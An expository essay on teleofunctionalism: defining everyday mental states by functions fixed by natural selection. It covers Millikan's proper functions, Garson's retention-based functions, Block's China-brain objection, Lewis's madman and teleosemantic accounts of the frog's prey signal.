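# Everyday mental states as functions fixed by natural selection

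## What are everyday mental-state attributions, and how can selection give a thing a function?

An everyday attribution of a mental state is an ordinary statement that someone intends, reasons, believes, wants or feels something. Philosophers disagree about what makes such a statement true. Some, drawing on evolutionary biology, propose to define intending, fearing and other mental states by their biological functions, in roughly the sense that the heart's function is to pump blood. They disagree over whether the function belongs to a representation inside the brain or to a capacity of the whole organism. Either way, these philosophers must explain how something nobody designed can have a function.

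A woman is running towards a bus stop, and a bystander says she is running because she intends to catch the bus. This explains her running and rules out other explanations that fit the same movements, such as exercise or flight from a dog. It also lets us predict that if a delivery van blocks the pavement, she will go round it. If the bus pulls away, she will probably slow down or wave at the driver. If she learns that the bus now leaves from another stop, she will turn and run the other way, though her intention stays the same. These predictions depend on further attributions, because if she believed the bus left in twenty minutes, she would have no reason to run.

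### Folk psychology and causal roles

Folk psychology is the usual name for this everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour by attributing mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) describes the dispute over how people do it. According to "theory theory", people apply a body of general principles about hidden mental causes, much as a physicist applies a theory about electrons. Simulation theorists hold that people use their own minds as models. The bystander imagines wanting to be on the bus, reasons about what to do as if they had that desire, and attributes the resulting decision to the woman. Others doubt that the practice is mainly for prediction, and argue that people use it largely to regulate one another's conduct.

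The philosopher Ruth Millikan, in *Explanation in Biopsychology*, also doubts that we predict behaviour mainly by attributing beliefs and desires. People behave alike in theatres and on the road, and they mostly do what they have said they will do, so an observer who knows these regularities can predict their behaviour without thinking about their minds. Without such regularities, we predict poorly, as when two friends lose each other in the crowd at a fair and each tries in vain to guess where the other will go. The order in which children learn to understand mental states also varies between countries. In studies of more than 500 preschool children in the United States, Canada, Australia and Germany, 80% followed a common sequence, in which they grasped that people can hold different beliefs before grasping that someone may not know a fact. Chinese and Iranian children learned these two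 things in the opposite order.

All of this concerns how people attribute mental states, and it leaves open what the states are. Most people can recognise water without knowing its chemistry, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) makes the same comparison for the mind. Theorists who appeal to biological function usually aim to explain the real nature of mental states, and everyday skill in spotting those states doesn't make people experts on their nature. People could also be attributing states that don't exist. Paul Churchland has argued that folk psychology embodies a theory, that the theory is probably false, and that nothing in the head corresponds to its terms.

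Causal-role functionalism, which became prominent in the last third of the twentieth century, is the view that a mental state's typical causes and effects define it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates the view with a deliberately crude account of pain. Bodily injury tends to cause pain, which tends to produce anxiety, a belief that the body has come to harm and a desire for the pain to stop. Pain also leads to wincing or moaning unless some stronger desire interferes. On this account, whatever state plays this role in a creature is pain in that creature. In humans it may be the firing of certain nerve fibres, while in an imagined Martian it might be a silicon-based state.

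The account mentions other mental states on purpose. Behaviourists had tried to define each state by dispositions to behave, and the attempt failed because no mental state leads to any particular behaviour by itself. A man who believes that it will rain leaves his umbrella at home if he enjoys singing in the rain. But a definition of pain that mentions belief, and a definition of belief that mentions desire, look likely to end in a circle. David Lewis, building on a technique of Frank Ramsey's, found a way out. One joins the generalisations about pain into a single sentence, puts a variable in place of each mental term, and asserts that some set of states fits the whole:

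$$\exists x\,\exists y\,\exists z\,\exists w\,(\text{injury tends to cause } x \,\wedge\, x \text{ tends to produce } y, z \text{ and } w \,\wedge\, x \text{ tends to produce wincing or moaning})$$

Here $x$, $y$, $z$ and $w$ take the places of pain, the belief, the desire and the anxiety, respectively. The sentence now contains no mental words, and it specifies all four states together by their positions in the network. One could treat the woman's intention the same way by listing its usual causes (she wants to get to work and believes that the bus goes there) and usual effects (running, waving, going round the van).

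This is a stronger claim than that mental states have functions. As the entry on functionalism in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) explains, the functionalist holds that having the function is all there is to being the state. If the essential function of memory is to keep information until it is needed, then whatever does this in a suitable system is a memory, just as one might count anything that traps or kills mice as a mousetrap. But "function" can mean either what a thing does or what it is for. A mousetrap with a rusted spring has no tendency to kill mice, but that is still what it is for, and most people would still call it a mousetrap. Teleofunctionalism is the view that a kind of mental state is defined by its function in this second sense, its purpose. A mousetrap gets its purpose from its maker, so minds need some other source.

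### How selection gives a heart its function

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Doctors find the noise useful, but nobody thinks hearts are for thumping. Examining a living heart won't show why, since it does both with every beat. The explanation lies in how hearts evolved. Suppose the hearts in an ancestral population varied, and some pumped better than others. Animals with better pumps survived longer and left more offspring, which inherited the genes for such hearts. All these hearts thumped, but the thumping made no difference to which animals bred, so only the pumping helps explain why animals have hearts today.

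Pumping is therefore a selected function of the heart. Schematically:

> A trait $T$ has the function $F$ if and only if past $T$s' doing $F$ helps to explain why $T$s exist now.

"Explain" here refers to ordinary causal history. Earlier $T$s did $F$, which caused $T$ to spread or persist in competition with the alternatives, and present $T$s descend from those earlier ones. Present $T$s are therefore explained by the effects of earlier $T$s, so no effect has to come before its cause.

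A trait can have a function that it has rarely performed. Millikan mentions a rumoured ability of human babies to hibernate instantly in very cold water. Few babies can ever have needed it, but it has a biological function if it saved enough of them to fix the relevant genes. If it arose only as a by-product of something else, it has no function, even if it helps a baby survive. How far back to look is less settled. A penguin's flippers descend from limbs that selection once favoured for flight, but flying is no longer their function, so some theorists count only recent selection.

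The philosopher Justin Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, gives three reasons for defining function by selection. First, the definition separates functions from lucky accidents. A nose helps its owner breathe and also holds up glasses, but only breathing is its function. Second, it shows how stating a trait's function can explain why the trait is there, as when biologists propose that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. Third, it allows a thing to have a function it cannot perform.

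The last of these matters most to Millikan (1989), who defends her own version of the idea in *In Defense of Proper Functions* under the name "proper function". A diseased heart may be unable to pump, although pumping is clearly what it is for. On Millikan's account, it is still a heart because it comes from the same line of copying as other hearts, and its function is to pump because pumping kept that line going. Neither fact depends on what this heart can do. Typical performance can't determine which category an item belongs to, because some functional items fail most of the time; the typical mating display quite possibly attracts no mate. Resemblance can't determine it either, since a piece of driftwood can look exactly like an oar without being one. A heart that fails to pump falls short of a norm, but the norm is descriptive. Calling the heart defective compares its performance with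 its ancestry and implies nothing about what anyone ought to do.

William Harvey discovered the function of the heart without having heard of natural selection, and several critics have used his case to argue that selection cannot be part of what "function" means. Millikan replies that her definition is theoretical, not an analysis of the word. It is like the statement that water is H₂O, which was true of what people drank long before anyone knew it. This reply meets the objection, but it depends on a factual assumption that a single kind of history underlies nearly all the cases. "Jade" turned out to name two different minerals, and "function" might likewise turn out to cover several unrelated things. Others define function without appealing to history, and *Teleosemantics without Etiology* (2022) is one attempt to explain what mental states are about in this way.

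### Functions of things that are new

Unlike a heart, which descends from a long line of earlier hearts, the woman's intention to catch this bus has no ancestors, at least under that description, because selection on her own ancestors had nothing to do with buses. If functions came only from a thing's own lineage, the definition would be of little use for most intentions and fears.

Millikan deals with this by adding derived functions. An item has a derived function if it was produced by a mechanism that normally performs its own function by producing items like it. A photocopier is a simple example. Its general function is to produce a sheet that matches whatever sheet someone puts in. Given a particular drawing, it has the function of producing that pattern, even if no copier has ever produced it before.

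Imprinting in ducklings is a biological example. The mechanism behind it has the function of storing in a duckling's memory the look of whichever bird is its mother. Each duckling has a different mother, so this general function gives each one's memory a different specific function. If a duckling is its mother's first, its memory may have the function of enabling it to recognise her, which no biological item has ever had before. The memory can also fail. If the first moving thing the duckling sees is a farmer, the mechanism may store the farmer's look, and the memory then leads the duckling to the farmer even though its function is to help the duckling find its mother.

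Millikan suggests that beliefs and desires get their specific functions in much the same way. Humans inherit capacities for forming concepts, and for forming beliefs and desires that use them. People apply these capacities to whatever they encounter, so someone in a modern city can form beliefs and desires about buses. The suggestion is plausible as an account of how new beliefs and desires get functions. But it makes each one's function depend entirely on the capacity that produced it, and Garson thinks that in some cases this appeal to the producer is unnecessary.

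### Selection within a lifetime

Garson starts from cases that many theorists already accept. An animal in a cage runs, jumps and pulls a lever, but only pulling the lever brings a food pellet. Lever-pulling then becomes more frequent than the other behaviours. The animal now pulls the lever because doing so has produced food, and the same form of explanation was used to identify the heart's function. Millikan agrees that such learning creates functions, arguing that each new pull is a kind of copy of earlier ones. Garson finds it more natural to say that the animal has retained one disposition and dropped the rest. If he is right, functions don't depend on copying. He proposes a wider rule, on which a function of a trait is any activity that helped the trait to be reproduced, or merely retained, in preference to alternatives within a population.

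Garson's rule matters most for synapses, the junctions through which neurons pass signals. Synapses do not reproduce, but some of them compete. In a normal kitten, most of the relevant neurons in the visual cortex respond to either eye. In the 1960s, Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel found that if they deprived a newborn kitten of sight in one eye, most of these neurons came to respond only to the other eye, even after the deprivation ended. Disuse alone does not explain the change, because a kitten deprived of sight in both eyes keeps neurons that respond to either eye. Wiesel and Hubel inferred that active synapses from the good eye had driven out the inactive ones. Under Garson's rule, the surviving synapses thereby acquired the new function of carrying visual information to the rest of the brain, because doing this is what led them to survive.

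He does not extend this to every change in the brain. When two neurons strengthen their connection only because one often activates the other, nothing has competed, so no new function arises. Neuroscientists disagree about how much of brain development involves competition, so the number of functions that arise under this rule may be large or fairly small.

Millikan can reach a similar verdict about the kitten using derived functions. The brain's general capacity to select among synapses presumably evolved because it helped animals adapt, and each new arrangement of synapses would inherit a function from that capacity. Garson grants that this works but objects that the insistence on copying has no independent justification. The disagreement would matter for a learner whose learning mechanism had no selected function. The learner's states could not inherit functions from that mechanism, but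 on Garson's rule, competition among them could still produce functions.

Critics object that retention is common in nature. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, yet hardness is surely not a function of rocks. Garson replies that the rocks do not form a population, since the survival of one makes no difference to the survival of another. Karen Neander then suggested a pile in which the harder rocks grind down the softer. Garson answers with a measure from John Matthewson, the share of possible pairs in a group that affect each other's prospects. In a pyramid of ten rocks, only neighbours touch, which gives 18 pairs out of 45, or 0.4. In a newborn rat, by contrast, several motor neurons connect to each muscle fibre, and two weeks later only one does, so the success of any one connection means the failure of all the others.

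The measure separates the two cases, but Garson admits that any cut-off, such as 0.5, would be somewhat arbitrary, and if being a population is a matter of degree, the rocks have a very low degree of function. A deeper difficulty comes from Garson's argument for dropping the copying requirement, which was that retention already satisfies the reasons for defining function by selection. Tim Lewens had pointed out that the same reasoning seems to cover the mere sorting of pebbles by the sea. The population requirement blocks that result, but it needs its own defence, as the copying requirement did.

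### The kind of a state and what it is about

The bystander's remark about the woman has two parts. "She intends" names a kind of state, and "to catch the bus" gives its content, or what the state is about. Either can change while the other stays the same. If she also intends to buy bread, she has two states of the same kind with different contents. If she hopes that the bus is late and the driver fears that it is, their states differ in kind but have the same content. So explaining what makes a state an intention or a fear doesn't yet explain what makes it about a bus.

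Teleofunctionalism explains what makes a mental state the kind of state it is. Fear, for instance, might be the state whose selected function is to get an animal out of danger. Teleosemantics explains content, holding that what a representation is about depends on the functions of the mechanisms that produce or use it. Millikan holds both views. Her milder claim is that belief, desire and memory are biological categories, as broad as *limb* or *eye*. She calls it "more contentious" to say that biological function also marks out the belief that it is raining as a type, and this claim needs the apparatus of derived functions to be believable at all. Even then, she sorts beliefs by the conditions that must hold in the world for them to help the organism in the way such states have helped in the past, rather than directly by function.

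A theorist can accept either view and reject the other. Someone might define fear by its function, and hold that a particular fear is about dogs because of its inferential links to other thoughts about dogs. Someone else might define belief by its causal role, as a state that perception produces and that combines with desire to produce action, and hold that selected functions determine which belief a given state is. But if belief-forming systems have the function of forming true beliefs, as Millikan thinks, then anyone who defines belief by its function must assume that beliefs have some content.

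Teleosemantics may not be able to explain even that much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the question of why a state has one content rather than another from the question of why it has any content at all, and notes that the debate has tended to concentrate on the first. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleosemantics works well for an organism whose inner states already guide its behaviour in an organised way, but fails to explain how representation first arose, because it assumes the organisation whose first appearance needs explaining. Defining fear by what it is for does not obviously raise the same problem, since the definition need not begin with representations.

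## Why define a mental state by what it is for rather than by what it does?

The argument for preferring teleofunctionalism to causal-role functionalism runs roughly like this:

A state is a pain, a belief or an intention because of its role, and states made of quite different materials can have the same role. The role can't consist of the state's actual causes and effects, because some things with the right causes and effects have no mind, and some people's mental states have the wrong causes and effects. So the role must be what the state is supposed to do. In creatures that nobody designed, only natural selection can make it true that a state is supposed to do something, so what kind of mental state it is depends on the function it was selected for.

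Causal-role functionalists reject the claim about causes and effects. Other philosophers accept that mental states have purposes but deny that the purposes come from natural selection.

### Block's nation

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, argues that causal-role functionalists credit too many things with minds. In the simplest version of their theory, mental states are entries in a machine table, which lists what a system does next given its present state and its latest input. Block's example is a machine that sells Coke for ten cents and takes nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents):

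| Input | In state 1 | In state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | Gives nothing, goes to state 2 | Gives a Coke, goes to state 1 |
| Dime | Gives a Coke, stays in state 1 | Gives a Coke and a nickel, goes to state 1 |

The table doesn't specify what the two states are made of. On a crude reading, state 1 is a desire for a dime and state 2 is a desire for a nickel. No functionalist believes a Coke machine has desires, but machine functionalists make the same kind of claim about the much larger table that describes a person.

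Block then imagines that the government of China agrees to run such a table for an hour. Each of a billion citizens gets a two-way radio and one simple task. When satellites display a certain symbol and a certain signal arrives, the citizen sends a specified reply and changes the symbol. The radios link the citizens to an artificial body that looks like yours, and the table they carry out describes you. An hour is long enough because the table specifies what the system would do given any input, and that can be true of a system however briefly it exists.

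If someone burns the artificial body's hand, the nation enters the state that corresponds to your pain, and the body screams and pulls its hand away. According to machine functionalism, the nation is in pain. Block doubts that the nation has any mental states, and especially that it feels anything.

He admits that such intuitions are fallible. Brain tissue doesn't look capable of feeling either, but we know that it is because we have brains and feelings. We have no such knowledge about nations. Nor can we infer pain from the screams, because somebody designed the system to mimic human screams, and this is enough to explain them. *Four Challenges to Functionalism* concludes that if the nation has no mental states like ours, then functionalism of almost any variety is false.

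Hilary Putnam, an early functionalist, had already tried to exclude swarms of bees by stipulating that nothing able to feel pain has parts with the same sort of organisation as the whole. Block replies with a counterexample in which people smaller than electrons fly fleets of tiny spaceships so as to mimic our elementary particles, forming matter that behaves just like carbon and oxygen. You settle in their part of the universe, eat and breathe this matter, and after a few years consist mainly of their ships. Surely you can still feel pain, although everything in your body now depends on parts that have minds.

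Defining mental states by their selected functions separates these two cases without a special rule. The colonist's nervous system grew through mechanisms that natural selection kept because of what nervous systems do, and replacing its atoms with tiny spaceships doesn't change that history. The radio network exists because officials wanted to copy a mind, and there were no earlier networks that survived because their messages steered a body away from fire.

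It seems strange that the nation would lack a mind only because of its history. Suppose that networks of this kind had reproduced and competed for a million generations, and that the ones whose messages kept their artificial bodies safe had spread. The radio messages would then have all the selected functions that teleofunctionalism requires. Anyone who thought the original nation mindless because it was a crowd of people with radios will probably think the same of this one. If so, the missing history was not the reason for their doubt. A teleofunctionalist can dismiss the intuition about the evolved nation as unreliable, but then the intuition about the original nation is poor evidence for teleofunctionalism.

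A further difficulty is that the officials who designed the network gave each citizen a task, so the network does have purposes. If any purpose were enough, the nation would qualify as having mental states. A teleofunctionalist can answer that imitating a pain signal is a different purpose from protecting a body. But the officials could have issued the same instructions because they wanted the network to protect its body. To exclude that nation too, the teleofunctionalist has to require that the purpose come from natural selection, and the example gives no reason for that requirement.

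### Lewis's madman

David Lewis described the opposite problem in his 1980 essay "Mad Pain and Martian Pain". He imagined a madman whose pain has unusual causes and effects. According to Closer to Truth's summary, *Lewis's Analytic Functionalism and Causal Role Identity Theory*, exercise causes the man's pain, and the pain makes him concentrate instead of recoil. Lewis thought that such a man would really be in pain, which could not be true if being in pain just meant having a state with the usual causes and effects.

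Identifying pain with a type of nerve activity would include the madman, but as *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011) points out, it would exclude Martians who behave as we do but have quite different insides. Lewis's compromise is that someone is in pain if they have the state that typically plays the role of pain in the appropriate population. On this view, the madman is in pain because he is human and has the state that plays this role in most humans.

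If the madman is in pain because of what his state does in most other people, then killing those people might end his pain without changing anything in his body, an odd consequence called "anesthesia by genocide". A disease that gave everyone pains like his might have the same effect. Teleofunctionalists avoid this by classifying his state by its evolutionary history, which later deaths or diseases can't change, rather than by what it does in most people now. His state comes from a mechanism that spread because it responded to injury, so on their view it is still pain, much as a diseased heart is still a heart.

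This answer assumes that we can identify the madman's state as the human pain mechanism gone wrong. We can't do so from its causes and effects, which are all abnormal, so we must rely on its ancestry and its place in the nervous system. Here teleofunctionalism comes close to the identity theory, although it still allows that Martians with their own selection history could be in pain.

Less fanciful cases raise the same problem. Koons and Pruss, in *Must Functionalists Be Aristotelians?*, mention locked-in syndrome, in which an injury prevents nearly all behaviour, so the patient's remaining dispositions to behave may not distinguish one mental state from another. They also imagine someone wearing a bomb that will explode if she receives a certain input while in a certain state. She never receives that input in that state, so the bomb never explodes and she still has a mind. But it is false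 that the input would lead her to the next state in the table, because it would kill her. Ruling out external interference doesn't solve the problem, since a fatal disease could take the bomb's place. Assuming that she survives doesn't solve it either, because a manipulator could be ready to force her brain to follow a script whenever it departed from it. If she happens to follow the script unaided, he never intervenes, yet most of the table's statements about what she would do are false.

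Koons and Pruss conclude that a theory of mind has to describe the *normal* connections among states, and that "normal" can't mean "likely". A badly injured part of the visual system may never do what it should. Defining "normal" by what other systems of the same type usually do is circular if the theory is supposed to explain what makes something a system of that type. Lewis can avoid this circularity by choosing populations biologically, say by species, but he still has trouble with a mind that is the only one of its kind.

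Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, gives a different reason to define mental states by their purposes. When a predator approaches, a deer sprints away erratically, while a sea hare (a marine slug) draws in its appendages and stops moving. Both are avoiding a predator, but their inputs, outputs and intermediate states differ so much that no single machine table fits both. Bauer thinks that different creatures could also represent how things are in very different ways. So functionalists who identify mental states with entries in a table make the same mistake they criticised in the identity theory, because they exclude creatures that do the same job differently. A causal-role functionalist could cover both animals with a coarser description, such as "reduces the risk from predators", but a description of actual effects leaves out the fact that a sea hare that fails to escape is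 still trying to avoid its predator.

Defining mental states by their evolutionary history also has a drawback. Critics often say that functionalists forget that pain is a feeling. Lewis (1983), in the *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, replies that he doesn't deny this, since having pain and feeling pain are the same thing. On his theory, then, how the madman feels depends partly on other people. A teleofunctionalist who agrees that having pain and feeling pain are the same must accept that how someone feels now depends partly on which of their distant ancestors survived.

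### Sober, Lycan and the hierarchy of purposes

Elliott Sober proposed to solve such problems by "putting the function back into functionalism", the title of one of his essays. Sober (1985) argues in *Panglossian functionalism and the philosophy of mind* that several criticisms of functionalism lose their force if "function" has the teleological sense used in biology rather than the sense that comes from machine tables. A machine table covers everything a system does in response to its inputs, including side effects, but two people's pains could have the same biological function and different side effects.

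Sober does not conclude that every mental state has a defining function. He warns against following Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, who believed that everything has a function and performs it perfectly. The ideas he calls Panglossian include the claim that selection must have given us rational ways of forming beliefs, and the claim that psychological functions distinguish psychological states from one another, which is close to teleofunctionalism itself. If nostalgia, say, were only a by-product of memory and attachment, it would have no selected function, but people would still feel it.

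Proust (2007), in *What is a mental function?*, argues that nobody should attribute a biological function without documenting a relevant history of selection. In her view, psychologists' talk of "perception", "working memory" and "motivation" doesn't meet this standard. It describes broad causal roles, and the categories come from a tradition, going back to Aristotle, of dividing the mind into faculties. The same standard applies to everyday categories such as belief and intention, so teleofunctionalists need evidence about their evolution as well as a definition.

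William Lycan developed the most detailed version of the view in his 1987 book *Consciousness*. He treats a person as something like an institution, whose departments have their own purposes and contain smaller departments. *An Account of the Relationship between Psychological Capacities and Neurobiological Activities* (Johnson, 2009) explains the idea with Lycan's invented example of face recognition. One subsystem works out the angle of the face, and an "analyser" encodes its features. A "librarian" compares the code with stored records, and a "public relations officer" sends the matching name to the speech system. The analyser contains a projector and a scanner, the scanner contains a light meter, and the light meter works by photosensitive chemicals. Parts at each lower level have simpler jobs and can be described with less mention of purposes, until only chemistry remains. There is then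 no reason to suspect that a little person inside the head does all the recognising.

Lycan also argues against rival notions of function. According to Piccinini's *Teleofunctionalism Uber Alles?*, he objects that causal-role functionalists don't specify which of a state's many causal relations matter. He also rejects the philosopher Robert Cummins's proposal that a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the larger system. Lycan argues that because any system has countless capacities, this proposal makes functions depend on what the observer finds interesting. A commenter on Piccinini's post replied that what we study may depend on our interests, but once a biologist has decided to investigate how rats move their whiskers, it is a matter of fact which neurons contribute and how. That reply seems right about explaining how a capacity works, but it doesn't settle which capacities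 a creature is supposed to have. The teleofunctionalist has to settle that to call the madman's pain abnormal.

Johnson's own objection is to Lycan's treatment of levels. Lycan places psychological capacities on the same scale as cells and molecules, so that a face recogniser consists of smaller devices just as a cell consists of molecules. Johnson replies that atoms, molecules and cells are different things, each composed of the ones before, whereas a segment of DNA, a gene and a carrier of hereditary information are one thing under three descriptions. It would be a mistake to look for the DNA among the parts of the gene. He thinks psychological capacities resemble the second case, since nobody has found a face-recognising device that is anything more than neurons and their activities. He therefore uses two scales, with levels of organisation for things and levels of explanation for descriptions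 of them.

The objection weakens Lycan's picture of the mind as a stack of components more than it weakens his use of purposes. "Carrier of hereditary information" itself describes what DNA is for. A capacity could also have a selected function without being a separate part of the brain, and a teleofunctionalist can accept Johnson's two scales.

### Can selection supply the norms?

Koons and Pruss agree that functionalists need purposes, but argue that selection can't provide them. They consider three possible sources. The first is the intentions of makers and users, which give a hammer its purpose. But if every mind needed a maker with a mind, the series of makers could never begin. The second is selection, which avoids this regress and which they regard as the most promising alternative to their own view. The third, which they favor and take from Aristotle, is a thing's nature. On this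 view, a thing is supposed to produce an effect in certain circumstances if its nature includes a power to do so. They acknowledge that this makes functionalism non-physicalist.

One objection to defining functions by natural selection is that selection requires reproduction, and we can't say what counts as reproduction without already mentioning functions. Offspring are never exact duplicates, so a parent must pass on its essential features, which in living things are mostly functions. A selectionist can answer this fairly easily by defining copying in causal terms, without mentioning functions. A child's heart copies a parent's in some respect if it resembles the parent's heart in that respect and would have differed if the parent's had.

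Another objection concerns the first animal with the neural structures responsible for consciousness, which Koons and Pruss call Sim. These structures had no selected function in Sim because they were new. They acquired one only in Sim's offspring, after helping Sim to reproduce. On this view, the offspring were conscious and Sim was not, even though they behaved alike, so consciousness as such seems to make no difference to behaviour.

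Garson's wider rule would shorten the delay if the new connections in Sim's brain outcompeted others during Sim's lifetime, but some delay would remain. A teleofunctionalist may also deny that functions need causal powers of their own. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, argues that selected functions can play a significant part in physiologists' explanations without such powers. This makes the result tolerable for belief, because Sim had a state that guided its behaviour just as its offspring's beliefs guided theirs, and we only decline to call that state a belief. The objection remains as strong for consciousness, because whether Sim felt anything doesn't seem to be a question about which word to use.

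In their last argument, they imagine a world much like ours, except that any organism on earth that is about to die vanishes to a distant region, the Great Grazing Ground, and a fake corpse replaces it. The organism dies on arrival. Nothing in the region can affect anything outside it, so evolution on earth proceeds as usual and, according to the selectionist, produces minds.

In a second imagined world, everything outside the Grazing Ground is the same, but inside it aliens rescue every arrival, make it fertile again, and do the same for its descendants for ever. Koons and Pruss argue that because no organism in this world dies or stops reproducing, there is no selection, and therefore no functions and no minds, even on earth. But the two earths are physical duplicates, so the aliens would determine whether earth's animals have minds without being able to affect them in any way. Koons and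 Pruss call this "worse than magic".

The best reply is that selection on earth never stopped. An animal that vanishes leaves no more offspring on earth, whether it then dies or lives for ever. Animals with better hearts vanish later and leave more offspring behind, so pumping still helps to explain why earth's animals have hearts. The rescued animals also don't belong to the same population as those on earth, because what happens to them makes no difference to the animals there. A selectionist has no reason to count survival away from earth, though Koons and Pruss could insist on counting it. If they changed the story so that selection on earth did stop, earth's history would be different and the two earths would no longer be duplicates.

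This reply doesn't help with Swampman, a duplicate that forms by chance and exactly matches a person, because their histories do differ. It also doesn't explain why ancestry should set a standard for a living creature. Bauer points out that some lineages die out and others don't, and that it is unclear why the survivors should have met any standard. Millikan would reply that her norms are only descriptive. But *Teleological Functionalism* (1997) raises a related objection, that knowing what served one's ancestors isn't enough to know what one is doing now, let alone what one should be doing.

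One way to keep purposes without ancestry is to define them by what a part contributes to the organism. *The Ontology of Functional Mechanisms* defines functions as stable causal contributions to an organism's objective goals, chiefly survival and inclusive fitness (roughly, success in passing on genes through its own offspring and those of relatives). Koons and Pruss don't discuss this source of norms, and on such a view Sim's offspring need not be the first to benefit. The view raises the question of where a contribution has to be stable, since few organs contribute to survival everywhere. Koons and Pruss raise this problem for a related theory that defines functions by present prospects of survival and reproduction. They argue that if the theory appeals to a species' normal environment, and that environment is the one in which members of the species tend to reproduce, the definition is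 circular.

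## How do brain-centred theories get content from selected functions?

Having a selected function is not enough to make a state about something. A heart has a selected function, for example, but it isn't about blood. So anyone who thinks that "belief" and "desire" refer to representations in the brain still has to explain how those representations get their content. Philosophers who try to derive that content from selected functions have mainly debated the example of a frog.

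When something small and dark moves past a frog, cells in its visual system fire and its tongue shoots out. Most such things were flies where the frog's ancestors lived. When the frog snaps at a black pellet that someone has flicked past it, the cells' signal is false if it means "fly" or "food", but true if it means "something small and dark is moving".

On the crudest theory of content, a signal represents whatever causes it, so the frog can never be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that every apparent error becomes part of the content. Pellets can cause the signal, so it must mean "fly or pellet", or anything else that sets it off. Philosophers, following Jerry Fodor, call this the disjunction problem. Functions may offer a solution because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it, as a diseased heart does.

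Fred Dretske accordingly proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. In his strict sense, a state $R$ indicates a condition $C$ only if $C$ actually obtains and, given suitable background conditions,

$$P(C \mid R) = 1$$

Nothing can indicate falsely, but something whose function is to indicate $C$ may fail to do so, and that failure would be a misrepresentation. Dretske himself saw a difficulty with this. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them towards magnetic north, and so down into mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their deaths. The bacteria's magnets then misrepresent if their function is to indicate low oxygen, but they work perfectly if it is to indicate the local magnetic field. The bacteria have only ever found low oxygen by following the magnetic field, so selection favoured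 indicating both. The same difficulty arises with the frog, which finds flies only by the light they reflect.

### Three rules for the frog's signal

Millikan starts from how the frog uses the signal. On her theory, every representation passes from a producer to a consumer, and selection or learning has shaped the two to work together. Here the visual system is the producer and the prey-catching mechanism is the consumer. The signal means whatever it had to correspond to, on past occasions, for the consumer to perform its function in the usual way. Prey-catching mechanisms spread because they got food into frogs, so that is their function, and performing it in the usual way required food where the tongue went. The signal therefore means, roughly, "frog food here, now". It doesn't mean "fly", since other edible insects would have served as well, or "small dark thing", since catching inedible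 ones did frogs no good.

Critics have objected that this rule gives the signal too much content, since past snaps also needed oxygen and gravity to succeed. Millikan's defenders can exclude these by counting only conditions specific to the signal, because oxygen and gravity are present whether or not the cells fire. Infection is harder to exclude, because a diseased fly would have harmed the frog, so perhaps the signal means "uninfected food". Millikan replies that the visual system receives no information about infection, so it can't have the function of matching its signals to uninfected food. But most of the small dark things that ancestral frogs saw were presumably both edible and uninfected, so it isn't obvious why their appearance carries information about food but not about health.

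Neander starts from the producer. A system responds to something, in her sense, when that thing causes it to do something else. Her rule, in outline, is this:

> A sensory representation $R$ means that $C$ is present if natural selection favoured the system that produces $R$ because it produced $R$ in response to $C$.

A frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog possessed. So the signal means "something small, dark and moving". The sensitivity was worth having because such things were usually food, but that fact is not part of the signal's content.

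The visual system also responds to reflected light, so Neander needs a further clause to keep light out of the content. A signal represents the more distant of two causes if selection favoured responding to the nearer one because this was a means of responding to the distant one, and not the other way round. Frogs benefited from responding to light because it allowed them to respond to the objects that reflected it.

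Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, ties content to what he calls task functions. An outcome is a task function of a system if the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances, and if natural selection, learning or the outcome's contribution to the organism's own survival has stabilised its production. (In artefacts, a designer's intention can take the place of stabilisation.) Getting food is a task function of the frog's prey-catching system.

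The frog's signal correlates with many things, and Shea's rule selects the correlation that explains the system's success without help from any other. The correlation with nutritious flying objects explains on its own how snapping fed frogs, so the signal means "nutritious flying object". The correlation with small dark things explains this only if we add that small dark things were usually nutritious. Shea also offers a test, which is to imagine one correlation becoming stronger while everything else stays the same. Frogs would eat better if the signal coincided with food every time instead of most times, but they would gain much less if it coincided more exactly with small dark things, because some of those are pellets.

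The three rules lead to opposite conclusions in some cases. One is the pellet, and another is a hypothetical frog whose faulty visual system makes it snap at a large pale moth, which is good to eat.

| | What the signal means | Snap at a black pellet | Snap at a pale moth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Frog food here, now | Signal false | Signal true |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | Signal true | Signal false |
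| Shea | A nutritious flying object | Signal false | Signal true |

### When is the frog wrong?

For Neander, a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet has made no mistake. But frogs with damage to a brain region called the thalamus try to catch many unsuitable things, including an experimenter's hand and their own limbs, and her rule counts their signals as false. For Millikan and Shea, a frog can be wrong even when every part of it is working, because its surroundings may differ from those in which the mechanism evolved.

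Shea thinks it counts against Neander's theory that it makes a toad's signals true even when they are caused by small dark things that aren't flies. A toad that moves somewhere full of such things will do badly, and we would like to explain this by saying that it keeps misrepresenting them. Neander wants content to explain what neuroscientists are investigating, which is how the toad's visual system picks out its prey. Standard theories of vision hold that brains represent the visible surface of an object before they represent anything deeper about it. Cells in the toad's optic tectum fire at worm-like moving shapes whether or not these are edible, and Neander describes the cells as representing such shapes. Shea accepts that a more complicated visual system, such as ours, represents size and shape on the way to recognising a fly, but denies that the toad's simple mechanism does. Shea and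 Neander could agree on every fact about the cells and still disagree about this, because they want content to explain different things.

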